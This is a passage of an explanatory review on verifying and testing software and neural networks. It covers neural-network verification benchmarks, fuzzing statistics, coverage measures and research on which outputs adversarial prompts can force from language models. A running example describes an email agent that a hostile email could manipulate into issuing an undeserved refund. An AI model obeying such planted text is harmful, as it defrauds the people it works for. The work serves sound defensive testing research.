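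In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these collision-avoidance networks. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU can be active or inactive, which gives up to 2^300 (about 10^90) cases. Their method split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, and often had to split only about a tenth of them to settle the rest. They proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property, about distant and slower aircraft, for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but the method ran out of time on the remaining four. They also showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

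ACAS Xu is now a routine benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. The main track had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

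The 94% is a score on problems that people submitted because they suited a contest. Some are easy. A deliberately simple program that searches for counterexamples and then tries straight-line bounds, with no splitting, solved 46% of the problems. Others are simplified versions of real tasks. The benchmark for vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models, uses networks with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. Some of its problems vary a single pixel, and others vary all of them.

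Verification also takes a lot of computation on networks built to withstand small changes to their inputs, where proofs would be most welcome. In tests for one proposed benchmark, α,β-CROWN was allowed 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems from six such image classifiers. It left about 5% of the problems unsolved overall, and 14% for one classifier.

### What a correct proof can leave out

A correct proof about a network can still cover the wrong region of inputs. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests whether an indoor robot recognises objects when its camera moves, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for that region does not cover what happens when the robot turns its head. Regions this small are common because bounds get looser as regions grow, which tempts people to choose a region for which a proof is feasible.

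The property can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower, and found that it could in 35 networks. They later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. The counterexamples revealed the faulty property, but a property that is too weak produces none because the proof succeeds. For example, proving that a network never advises "clear of conflict" does not prove that it advises a turn in the right direction.

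Other proofs depend on a simplified model of the world. One competition benchmark concerns whether a controller stabilises a small drone, but it uses a second neural network to approximate the physics of the drone's motion, so a proof shows only that the controller stabilises the approximate drone. A proof about an ACAS Xu network also does not cover the sensors that supply its inputs or the aircraft's response to its advice.

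Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network that satisfies a property in theory can narrowly violate it in use. The 2026 competition tightened its rules on these borderline cases, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule for checking counterexamples removes the problem entirely.

Verifiers also have bugs, which can make their proofs wrong. The winning tool gave one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. One benchmark contains hard-to-find counterexamples, planted to expose tools that report false proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

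### Why the method has not reached whole language models

Choosing a region is harder for text because it has no obvious equivalent of changing a pixel slightly. A competition benchmark called safeNLP defines its regions using embeddings, lists of numbers with which a model represents a sentence. Some of its sentences ask a chatbot whether it is human. safeNLP uses variants of a sentence, made by changing letters or words or by rephrasing it, and draws the smallest box around their embeddings. The task is to determine whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

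The proof covers the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and not the much larger model that turns sentences into embeddings. The box may also miss a rephrasing that was not generated. It probably contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a failure found in the box might be one that no text can cause.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to get closer to a complete language model. For each word in a sentence, they took a region containing the embeddings of its synonyms and everything between them, which covers all combinations of synonyms without listing them. They wanted to bound how far parts of the model could differ from the simplified replacements that researchers use to interpret it. But carrying the region through successive layers often makes the bounds too loose to be informative, and they write that verifiers "do not scale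 yet to the full model". They instead rebuilt the region at every layer from sample sentences and checked each layer separately, mostly in GPT-2, a model from 2019. A region rebuilt from samples is not guaranteed to contain every combination of synonyms.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies its method to parts of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. For attention in the second layer, the method certified 48% of queries at a perturbation size of 0.001, while a standard bounding method certified 0.2%. This is real progress, but it is still far from proving that no email can make a current model issue an undeserved refund.

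### Which outputs a prompt can reach

To study complete language models, researchers choose a target output and search for a prompt that produces it, rather than choosing a region of inputs and bounding the outputs. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a desired state.

In *Taming AI Bots*, an early theoretical treatment of reachability, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argued that a well-trained chatbot can reach any meaning, though possibly with small probability. Their theory covers only meaningful sentences, so it excludes gibberish that an attacker could use.

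Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, allowed any sequence of tokens. They start from a fixed text x₀ and let someone place a prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. The model always picks its most likely next token, so that the same input gives the same output. The reachable output set is then

R_k(x₀) = {y : for some u of at most k tokens, the model continues u + x₀ with y}

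Raising the limit on prompt length can only enlarge this set. Even ten-token prompts are too numerous to try one by one, so the researchers used search methods. They built prompts of up to three tokens backwards, one token at a time, and for prompts of four to ten tokens they used gradients to choose promising token replacements. To keep the problem manageable, they looked only at the first token of the model's output.

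The main experiment used 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and tested whether adding a prompt could make each model produce the token that came next in the article. Prompts of up to ten tokens succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. This result is less surprising because language models learn to predict text like this and will often rank the right token highly without an added prompt.

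Less likely tokens were harder to reach. When the researchers targeted each of the 75 tokens that the model ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. But prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, and among the targets they reached, a token's rank was only weakly related to the prompt length needed. A low probability under ordinary prompts is therefore poor evidence that an output is unreachable.

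A successful search in these experiments proves that an output is reachable, because anyone can run the prompt and check, but a failed search doesn't prove that the output is unreachable, since a better search might have found a prompt. The experiments therefore give a lower bound on the reachable set, whereas verifiers compute over-approximations. Many of the 54% of targets that the search missed may be reachable with ten-token prompts.

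Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper bound, but only for self-attention, the component in which tokens exchange information. The fixed text contributes to the component's output, and part of that contribution may be at right angles to the target. The prompt has to cancel that part. If the part is larger than k times γ at any position, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target, where γ depends on the component's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the token embeddings. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) notes that this limit grows in proportion to k, so the theorem rules out less for longer prompts. The theorem does not extend to a full model, which stacks many such components with other calculations in between.

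The email agent differs from this set-up. An attacker's email comes after the shop's instructions, not before them, and can be thousands of tokens long. A refund also takes a sequence of correct tokens, so a prompt that produces the first one may still not trigger it. The three models were base models, which lack the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests. The results make it hard to argue that an output is unreachable because it is improbable, but they do not measure how easily someone could defraud the shop.

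Later work has tried to estimate reachable sets by sampling. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a conversation as a control process and divide the possible outcomes into N categories. The tester draws inputs at random from a chosen distribution and notes which categories turn up. To be confident, with at most a probability δ of error, of having seen every category that occurs with probability p or more, the tester needs at least

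m = max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples. With two categories, "safe" and "unsafe", p = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to 368. The formula requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so it works for models of any size.

Cheng and colleagues found that control often failed on simple tasks. They asked three small language models for stories with a given level of formality and told them after each attempt whether the result was too formal or too informal. None of the three could cover the full range of formality within five turns. When the first request included five examples, two of them could. When asked for a specific number of objects between 0 and 20, the best of several image generators was typically off by about 3.5.

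This is compatible with the finding that a few tokens can produce almost any likely output, because the two studies allow different inputs. Bhargava and colleagues searched through arbitrary token sequences for one that worked, whereas Cheng and colleagues drew from polite, fixed templates of the sort a user might write. Someone with a search program may therefore easily produce an output that ordinary users can't.

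The same difference limits what a sampling guarantee can show about attacks. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not carry over to a new distribution of inputs, a new way of scoring outputs or a new set of starting conversations. If 368 emails drawn at random from the shop's usual mail produce no undeserved refund, the shop can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its usual emails would produce one, but it has learned little about hostile emails.

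## Fuzzing: cost, undiscovered behaviour and false alarms

Fuzzing needs only a program and a stream of automatically generated inputs, not a proof or a sample of real use. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2025 Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects. But testers cannot easily tell what they have learned when a fuzzer finds nothing, or whether a crash it does find could happen in use.

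### The coverage-guided loop

Suppose the shop switches on attachments, and its email software uses a library to read PDF files. To fuzz the PDF reader, an engineer collects a few sample files, called seeds, and starts a program that repeats five steps:

1. Pick a file from the collection.
2. Mutate it, for instance by flipping some bits or deleting a block.
3. Run the PDF reader on the new file and record which parts of the code execute.
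4. If the reader crashes, save the file for an engineer to examine.
5. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, add it to the collection.

The last step can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the PDF reader checks that a file begins with the four characters "%PDF", comparing one character at a time and stopping at the first wrong one. A fuzzer that fills in four random bytes gets them all right about once in 256^4 attempts, or 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find them one at a time, because each correct byte makes the reader execute a little more code, and the fuzzer keeps the file that did so. If it changes one of the four bytes at random and always works from the latest file it kept, it needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts for each byte, or about 4,100 in total. This advantage disappears if the reader compares all four characters at once, which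 is one reason to start from valid PDFs.

Fuzzers that use coverage in this way are called greybox fuzzers, and those that ignore what happens inside the program are called blackbox fuzzers.

Neither kind can reveal a fault unless something detects it, so engineers usually add a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory. If the shop's software silently copied a customer's words into the developer message, no sanitizer would detect it, and the engineer would have to write a check that stops the program when this happens.

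Code coverage is also a poor guide for testing the language model itself, because the model runs nearly the same code for every text. Researchers have tried using the activity of its neurons instead.

### Why a library needs a harness

A fuzzer can feed files directly to a complete program, but a library is a collection of functions for other programs to call and has no starting point. The engineer therefore has to write a harness, a small program that takes bytes from the fuzzer, turns them into suitable arguments, calls the library's functions in a sensible order and cleans up before the next input. The harness determines which inputs the library can receive during the test. If the harness differs from the programs that use the library, the fuzzer will test the wrong inputs.

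A good harness can also get worse as the library changes. Görz and colleagues followed 342 OSS-Fuzz projects over several years and found that coverage mostly held up, even when nobody updated the harness. But about 5% of fuzzing targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. Common causes were new features that the harness did not exercise, new input checks that the generated inputs failed, and changes to the build process that left some targets out. In 2024, a security review of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that its developers had drastically reduced their fuzzing coverage by accident and had not noticed. A fuzzer that has lost coverage still runs every day, and people can mistake its lack of crashes for a lack of bugs.

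### Estimating what the fuzzer has not found

Suppose the fuzzer has run the PDF reader a million times without a crash. The inputs have followed thousands of paths through the code, but there may be others, and some of those may cause a crash. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input follows a path that no earlier input has followed.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, estimates how much fuzzing has missed using a method from ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest. Each input is treated as a captured insect and each path as a species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of insects caught. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces this formula, the Good-Turing estimator, to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

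To see why it works, suppose that 50 paths were seen exactly once in the million inputs. Pick one of the inputs at random and imagine that it came last. It would have discovered a new path only if no other input had followed the same one, which is true of 50 inputs in the million. The next input should have about the same chance:

50 / 1,000,000 = 1 / 20,000

The algebra gives the same answer. If each input has a probability pᵢ of following path i, the average chance that the next input after n others follows a new path is

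U(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of paths seen exactly once in n inputs is

E(f₁) = Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing the second sum by n gives U(n − 1), which is almost equal to U(n) when n is a million. The calculation assumes that inputs are independent and that the probabilities stay fixed, but it does not require knowing how many paths exist or how rare they are.

Böhme illustrated the method by running AFL, a popular greybox fuzzer, on the image library libjpeg-turbo:

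| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The estimate suggests continuing after 12 hours, when new paths were still common, and stopping after 24 hours. AFL's display showed only the time since the last new path, so a tester relying on it might have stopped at 12 hours, or continued past 24 because of one lucky find.

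Most new paths are harmless, so the discovery probability is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new bug, as long as a sanitizer or other check would detect that bug. This limit can be far above the actual risk, which is the safer error for a cautious tester. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, fuzzed four programs in which they could find bugs within a day. In each program, the Good-Turing estimate was on average more than 100 times the actual risk.

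### Whose next input?

The figure of one in 20,000 depends on the fuzzer as much as on the PDF reader, because it describes the next input that this fuzzer will generate from these seeds with these mutations. Böhme notes that all such claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If none of the seeds is an encrypted PDF and the mutations never produce one, the estimate does not cover the decryption code, even though a customer may send an encrypted invoice. A path that the fuzzer follows once in a billion inputs might also be one that a tenth of real attachments follow. The shop therefore cannot convert the figure into a failure rate for its customers.

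*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the residual-risk estimate to an attacker who has similar or fewer resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. The estimate does not cover someone who reads the library's source code and builds a malicious PDF by hand.

Coverage guidance causes another problem by changing the probabilities during the run. Once the fuzzer has saved a file that begins with "%PDF", it generates many more files that pass the first check, so the code behind that check becomes easier to reach. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the run goes on, but the Good-Turing estimator treats old and new inputs alike. The estimator therefore tends to underestimate the discovery probability, and a tester who trusts it may stop too early.

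Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. One counts rare behaviour only since the fuzzer last added files to its collection. The other makes a separate estimate for each file in the collection and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that file. Lee and Böhme report that the second kind did best in the earlier experiments and that the first still gave some underestimates.

The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high, even without adaptive bias, if the tester counts blocks of code instead of whole paths. An input follows exactly one path but can execute many new blocks. In an example by Lee and Böhme, the hundredth input to an imaginary program enters a rarely visited branch that is about 1,000 blocks long. The number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 1,021/100, or about 10, which is impossible for a probability. They fix this by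 counting the inputs that executed at least one of those 1,021 blocks. Three inputs did, which gives a sensible estimate of 3%.

They tested this on eight real programs with coverage guidance switched off, and the new estimator's median error was about a fifth of the Good-Turing estimator's. In the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell below one in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new estimate reached that level after seven minutes and the Good-Turing estimate after almost six hours. Overestimating the probability in this way wastes computing time, but underestimating it can falsely reassure testers.

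### How much code is left to reach

Testers would also like to know how much of the reachable code they have covered. They cannot simply compare it with all the code in the program, because some of that code may be impossible to execute. Species counting offers an estimate of the total:

paths found + (paths seen once)² / (2 × paths seen twice)

For libjpeg-turbo, this gives an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of a week, AFL had found 5,392. The second estimate was therefore too low, and the first was probably too high, since new paths had almost stopped appearing. This is only one run, but it shows that a claim such as "we have covered 98% of what is reachable" can be less certain than it sounds.

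Nobody yet knows how far to trust these estimates in general. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to test 12 estimators. The paper is a registered report, published before they ran the experiments, so it contains no results. The main obstacle is that nobody knows the right answer for a large real program, so they plan to generate 100 programs, averaging 100,000 lines, in which they decide what is reachable. On 32 real programs, they plan to check whether the estimates are consistent. For example, an estimate should stay about the same whether they group the fuzzer's inputs into 15-minute or 60-minute periods. They have some reason to doubt that it will, because an earlier study of a related testing problem found that the grouping did matter.

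Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) published a second plan, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, after earlier evaluations found that the estimators tend to underestimate reachable coverage. They want to test a proposed rule for when to trust an estimate, which is to wait until the number of items seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. They hypothesise that coverage guidance no longer distorts the figures much at that point. The mathematical result behind the rule covers the case where all items are equally likely, which is far from true of code. After a day of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, 95 paths had been seen once and 42 twice, so by this rule it was too early to trust the estimate.

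### Why each new bug costs more

A tester who finds nothing new can add more machines. How much this helps depends on whether the aim is to find the same bugs sooner or to find additional ones. Suppose the PDF reader has four bugs, each ten times rarer than the one before, and one machine runs a million inputs an hour:

| Inputs that trigger the bug | Average time on one machine | On ten machines | On 100 machines |
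|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours |

Ten machines find any given bug ten times as fast as one machine. But in ten hours, one machine can expect to find the first two bugs, ten machines the first three, and 100 machines the first four. Each further bug requires ten times as many machines.

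The factor of ten is invented, but real programs behave similarly. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time to fuzz nearly 300 open-source programs with the greybox fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer. In one set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would cut the average time to find the same vulnerabilities from five hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute. But the number of additional vulnerabilities rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of machines doubled. New coverage followed much the same pattern.

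Böhme and Falk simulated the 512 machines by recording runs on single processors and dividing the times by the number of machines. This assumes that machines can share their discoveries instantly and without overhead. Real machines would do worse, so finding new bugs probably takes more machines than these results suggest. Progress is also less smooth than the law suggests. In some programs even repeated doubling brought hardly any new coverage, whereas in libxml2, a library that reads XML files, coverage suddenly began to grow faster late in the run.

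A fuzzer on a computer the shop rents will therefore probably find the easy bugs overnight, and doubling the budget will add little. An attacker with the same set-up and twice as many machines would not find many more bugs than the shop did, but could quickly rediscover any that the shop found and left unfixed.

The law applies to a given fuzzer and set-up, so changing the seeds can be a better use of money than adding machines. Random mutation, for example, is very unlikely to produce a valid web request from nothing, however many machines run it. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 14 harnesses that had produced no crashes when started without seeds, reran them with seeds designed for each target, and found five real bugs.

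### Crashes that no real caller could cause

A crash during fuzzing is only a problem for users if some real program can call the library in the same way. Suppose the harness passes the PDF reader a 100-byte file but gives its length as 200 bytes. The reader reads past the end of the file and crashes. If the shop's software always passes the correct length, no email can cause this crash, so the call is possible but unreachable and the report is a false alarm.

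Such reports take time to investigate, because a crash looks much the same whether the library or the harness is at fault. Sheng and colleagues asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects to collaborate on AI-generated harnesses. More than half never replied and 10% refused. Those who replied worried most about a flood of false reports, which they had already experienced with earlier tools.

Sheng and colleagues built QuartetFuzz, a system in which language-model agents write harnesses and check them before fuzzing begins. The system applies four principles that the researchers drew from reviewing existing harnesses.

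| Principle | What it requires | How a PDF harness might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic correctness | The harness has no bugs of its own | It keeps data from the previous file, which cause a crash on the next one |
| API protocol compliance | The harness calls functions in a valid order and with valid arguments | It asks for page 1 before opening the file |
| Security boundary respect | The harness uses public functions instead of internal ones that skip safety checks | It sends the image decoder a negative width that the public function would reject |
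| Entry point adequacy | The harness targets functions that an attacker could exploit and that lead to the code under test | It tests a function that formats log messages |

The third principle is the most relevant to reachability. A crash is outside the threat model if it occurs only through an internal function and no harness using public functions can reproduce it. No tool can determine in every case whether such a harness exists. QuartetFuzz looks for a path from a public function in a call graph, usually one made by Joern, the analyser that missed so many calls in the two Python programs. If it finds no path, it falls back on an internal function, so a call missing from the graph can lead it to test the library through an internal function even when a public one reaches the same code.

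The system checks the first two principles by attacking its own harness. An agent writes inputs meant to expose a particular mistake, then checks whether each one crashes the harness and whether it reaches the intended function. When the researchers turned off these attacks in a test on 100 cases, 12 harnesses that would otherwise have worked compiled and ran but never reached their target.

### How to read the false-alarm rates

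Sheng and colleagues list false-positive rates of up to 94% for earlier tools. QuartetFuzz submitted 42 bug reports on 23 projects. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 29 of them, rejected two, and not yet reviewed the other 11. The researchers report a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which is two out of all 42 reports. Counting only the 31 reviewed reports, the rate is 6.5%.

The contrast between 94% and 4.8% exaggerates the improvement, because the two figures measure different things. A tool called NEXZZER filtered out 94% of its 7,291 crashes as misuse of the library, while 4.8% is the share of reports that maintainers rejected after QuartetFuzz had done its own filtering. Before filtering, QuartetFuzz's main run produced 81 crashes. The system attributed 44 of them (54%) to its own faulty harnesses and dealt with those before they reached a maintainer.

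Filtering crashes after they occur can also save a lot of work. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *CKGFuzzer* that using a language model to analyse crashes reduced manual review by 84.4%. But any filter can discard a real bug by wrongly attributing the crash to the harness. A low rate of rejected reports does not rule out such mistakes, because maintainers never see the discarded crashes.

### Bad harnesses also hide bugs

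Harnesses written by people have the same faults. Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to audit 586 harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects, most of which experienced developers had written and reviewed. They checked only the first two principles, since a library's own developers may have good reasons to test internal functions. The audit cost about $720 and found 53 violations, of which maintainers confirmed 45 and fixed 35. Fourteen of the faulty harnesses had produced false crashes.

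Other harnesses had been testing very little. After repair, one for the image-processing library OpenCV covered nearly 11 times as much code in a one-minute run, and one for libyaml, which reads and writes configuration files, covered 14 times as much. The exact ratios are uncertain because the runs were short, but the original harnesses were plainly missing most of what they were meant to test.

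A harness for OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, called functions in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected the order, the fuzzer found a bug in the code for DES, an old encryption method. The bug was more than 25 years old and could make the code read past the end of a block of memory. In tidy-html5, a tool that cleans up web pages, adding a missing call exposed a memory leak. In both cases, the harness had prevented the fuzzer from reaching a bug that a correct caller could trigger.

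These audits also suggest that some real programs make invalid calls. If experienced developers break a library's rules in their harnesses, application programmers probably do too. A maintainer can reasonably reject a report that depends on a wrong length or a wrong order of calls, because the documentation forbids it, but the shop still has to check how its own software calls the library. The most direct way is to email the file that caused the crash through a test copy of the whole system. If the system crashes, the input is reachable, whatever the documentation allows. If it does not, the engineer still has to find out whether the harness made an invalid call or the email software merely blocked this particular file.

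## Coverage measures for neural networks and the problem of invalid inputs

Code coverage can help a fuzzer test a PDF reader, but it is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input. The network's learned behaviour is stored in its weights, so a single input can execute almost all of the code while testing very little of that behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked for coverage measures that are not based on code.

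### Counting neurons

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on this problem and traces the first measure to 2017, when Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number for each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

In 2018 Ma and colleagues refined the idea by recording each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. Their k-multisection coverage divides that range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests hit. Each neuron also has two regions outside the range, one below and one above. Boundary coverage counts how many of these the tests hit, and strong activation coverage counts only the upper ones.

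Suppose a network has three neurons, and the output of each ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data. A tester runs two ordinary images and then a picture of random noise:

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary image | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second ordinary image | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Random noise | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and four sections per neuron, the measures come out as follows:

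| Measure | After the two ordinary images | After adding the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Boundary coverage | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Strong activation coverage | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The noise raises all four measures, although nobody can say what the right answer to it would be.

In real networks, neuron coverage can be easy to max out, while boundary coverage is much harder to raise. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two test images can bring neuron coverage to 100% on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and that undiscovered errors remain after that. In *DeepHunter* (2018), the starting images covered only 0.1% of the boundary regions of one network. On another network, fuzzing that kept images when they added coverage raised boundary coverage from 0.7% to 10.3%.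 Boundary regions consist of neuron values outside the range produced by the training data, so a tester who wants to cover them has to look for unusual inputs.

### When invalid tests score as well as valid ones

An invalid input is a generated test that falls outside the system's intended domain and often has no correct answer. Conventional software usually has separate code for rejecting such inputs, so they add coverage only within that code. A digit classifier has no such code, so it labels a photograph of a shoe as a digit, using many of the same neurons it would use for an image of a real digit.

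In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) measured how much invalid inputs contribute to coverage. They ran three test generators (DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic) on each of eight classifiers, four for handwritten digits and four for photographed house numbers. They then sorted the generated images into valid and invalid and compared the two groups' coverage on the four measures above. On average, 42% of the images were invalid. In 72% of the 96 comparisons, the invalid images covered at least as much as the valid ones. In one example, adding invalid images raised the neuron coverage of a 52-neuron network from 69% to 81%.

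The 72% is somewhat inflated because DeepConcolic produced no valid images, so its invalid images could not lose any of its 32 comparisons. Without DeepConcolic, the invalid images matched or beat the valid ones in 38 of 64 comparisons (59%), including nine ties. This still shows that a tester cannot tell from a high coverage figure whether the test inputs were valid.

### How a model judges validity

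Dola and colleagues sorted the images with a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. They trained it on the same images as the classifier, so it rebuilt familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly. They classed an image as invalid if its reconstruction probability, a measure of how well the autoencoder could reconstruct it, fell below a threshold. For handwritten digits, they set the threshold at the value that best separated real digits from pictures of clothing.

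The autoencoder wrongly rejected only 0.3% of the real digits and wrongly accepted 1.4% of the clothes. But distinguishing digits from clothes is easier than deciding whether a distorted digit is still valid. A second generative model also classified many tests as invalid, but its counts often differed from the autoencoder's. For example, it rejected every handwritten digit that DLFuzz generated, whereas the autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of them for three of the networks and less than 1% for the fourth.

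Dola and colleagues also added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's search, so that it looked for images that were valid as well as likely to expose faults. This produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits as the original search. But the experiment used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to check whether the results were valid, so it could not reveal the autoencoder's mistakes.

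### What people recognised

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people whether the inputs produced by five generators were valid. The generators work in three ways. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the numbers inside a generative model that draws images. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves the points that control its curves.

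Each generator made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, all targeting the digit 5. All but DeepJanus also made 20 images from pictures of pizza, for a classifier of everyday objects. The researchers recruited 220 people online and assigned two to each image to say what it showed, if anything. They dropped images when the two disagreed about validity, which removed about a quarter of the house numbers. They also ran two automated validators, SelfOracle and the autoencoder from Dola and colleagues.

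| Generator | Handwritten digits valid: autoencoder | Handwritten digits valid: people | House numbers valid: autoencoder | House numbers valid: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 51% | 77% |
| DLFuzz | 37% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Feature Perturbations | 90% | 99% | 99% | 81% |
| DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 0% | 61% |

Overall, the automated validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but they failed badly in some cases. The autoencoder rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people had accepted. The training digits have a perfectly black background, whereas DLFuzz had added faint background noise, which people ignored. SelfOracle accepted all 99. On the everyday objects, both validators made the opposite mistake and accepted every image, including four from Sinvad that people agreed showed no real object.

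These errors change the meaning of the 72%. Some of the "invalid" images behind it were probably readable digits, so the figure compares images unlike the training data with images like it, not strictly unreadable images with readable ones. Riccio and Tonella tested only two of the eight networks and a single digit, so their results cannot be used to correct the figure.

A valid image can still be a bad test if its expected label is wrong. The generators treat every image made from a 5 as a 5 and count any other answer as an error. But people saw a 5 in only 38%, on average, of the house-number images they judged valid, and in only 9% of those made by Sinvad. Many of the reported errors may therefore have been correct answers.

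Validity is also different from reachability. Suppose the shop scans handwritten returns forms and uses a small network to read the order numbers. A dusty scanner could produce noisy digits like DLFuzz's, so the shop should test the network on them even though the autoencoder classifies them as invalid. A customer might also send a drawing instead of a form. The drawing can reach the software even though it has no correct reading as a number, and the software should reject it. Dola and colleagues suggest putting a detector for unfamiliar inputs in front of the network, and testing the detector on a wider range of inputs than the network itself.

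Many of the studies that Guo and colleagues surveyed check validity by measuring how much a test input differs from the original or by having someone look at it. A small difference shows only that little has changed, and a person looking at an image has to check whether its label still applies, as the house numbers show. The survey also found that researchers rarely test generative models. Of the studies surveyed, 64 use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

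### Choosing what to cover in a language model

Almost any text a person might send to a language model is a valid input, so the problem is irrelevant inputs rather than invalid ones. A recipe request would raise neuron coverage because it activates different neurons from a request for a bomb design, but it does little to test whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to count only the internal activity related to safety. They ran 100 harmful prompts through a model and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on, from four middle layers. They then used principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which these states varied most. A new prompt x gets a score for each direction:

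fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the 100 harmful prompts, and vⱼ is the direction. The simplest of the six RACC measures is the share of directions on which at least one test prompt scores above 5. Others count pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together, or clusters of similar prompts that the test prompts fall into.

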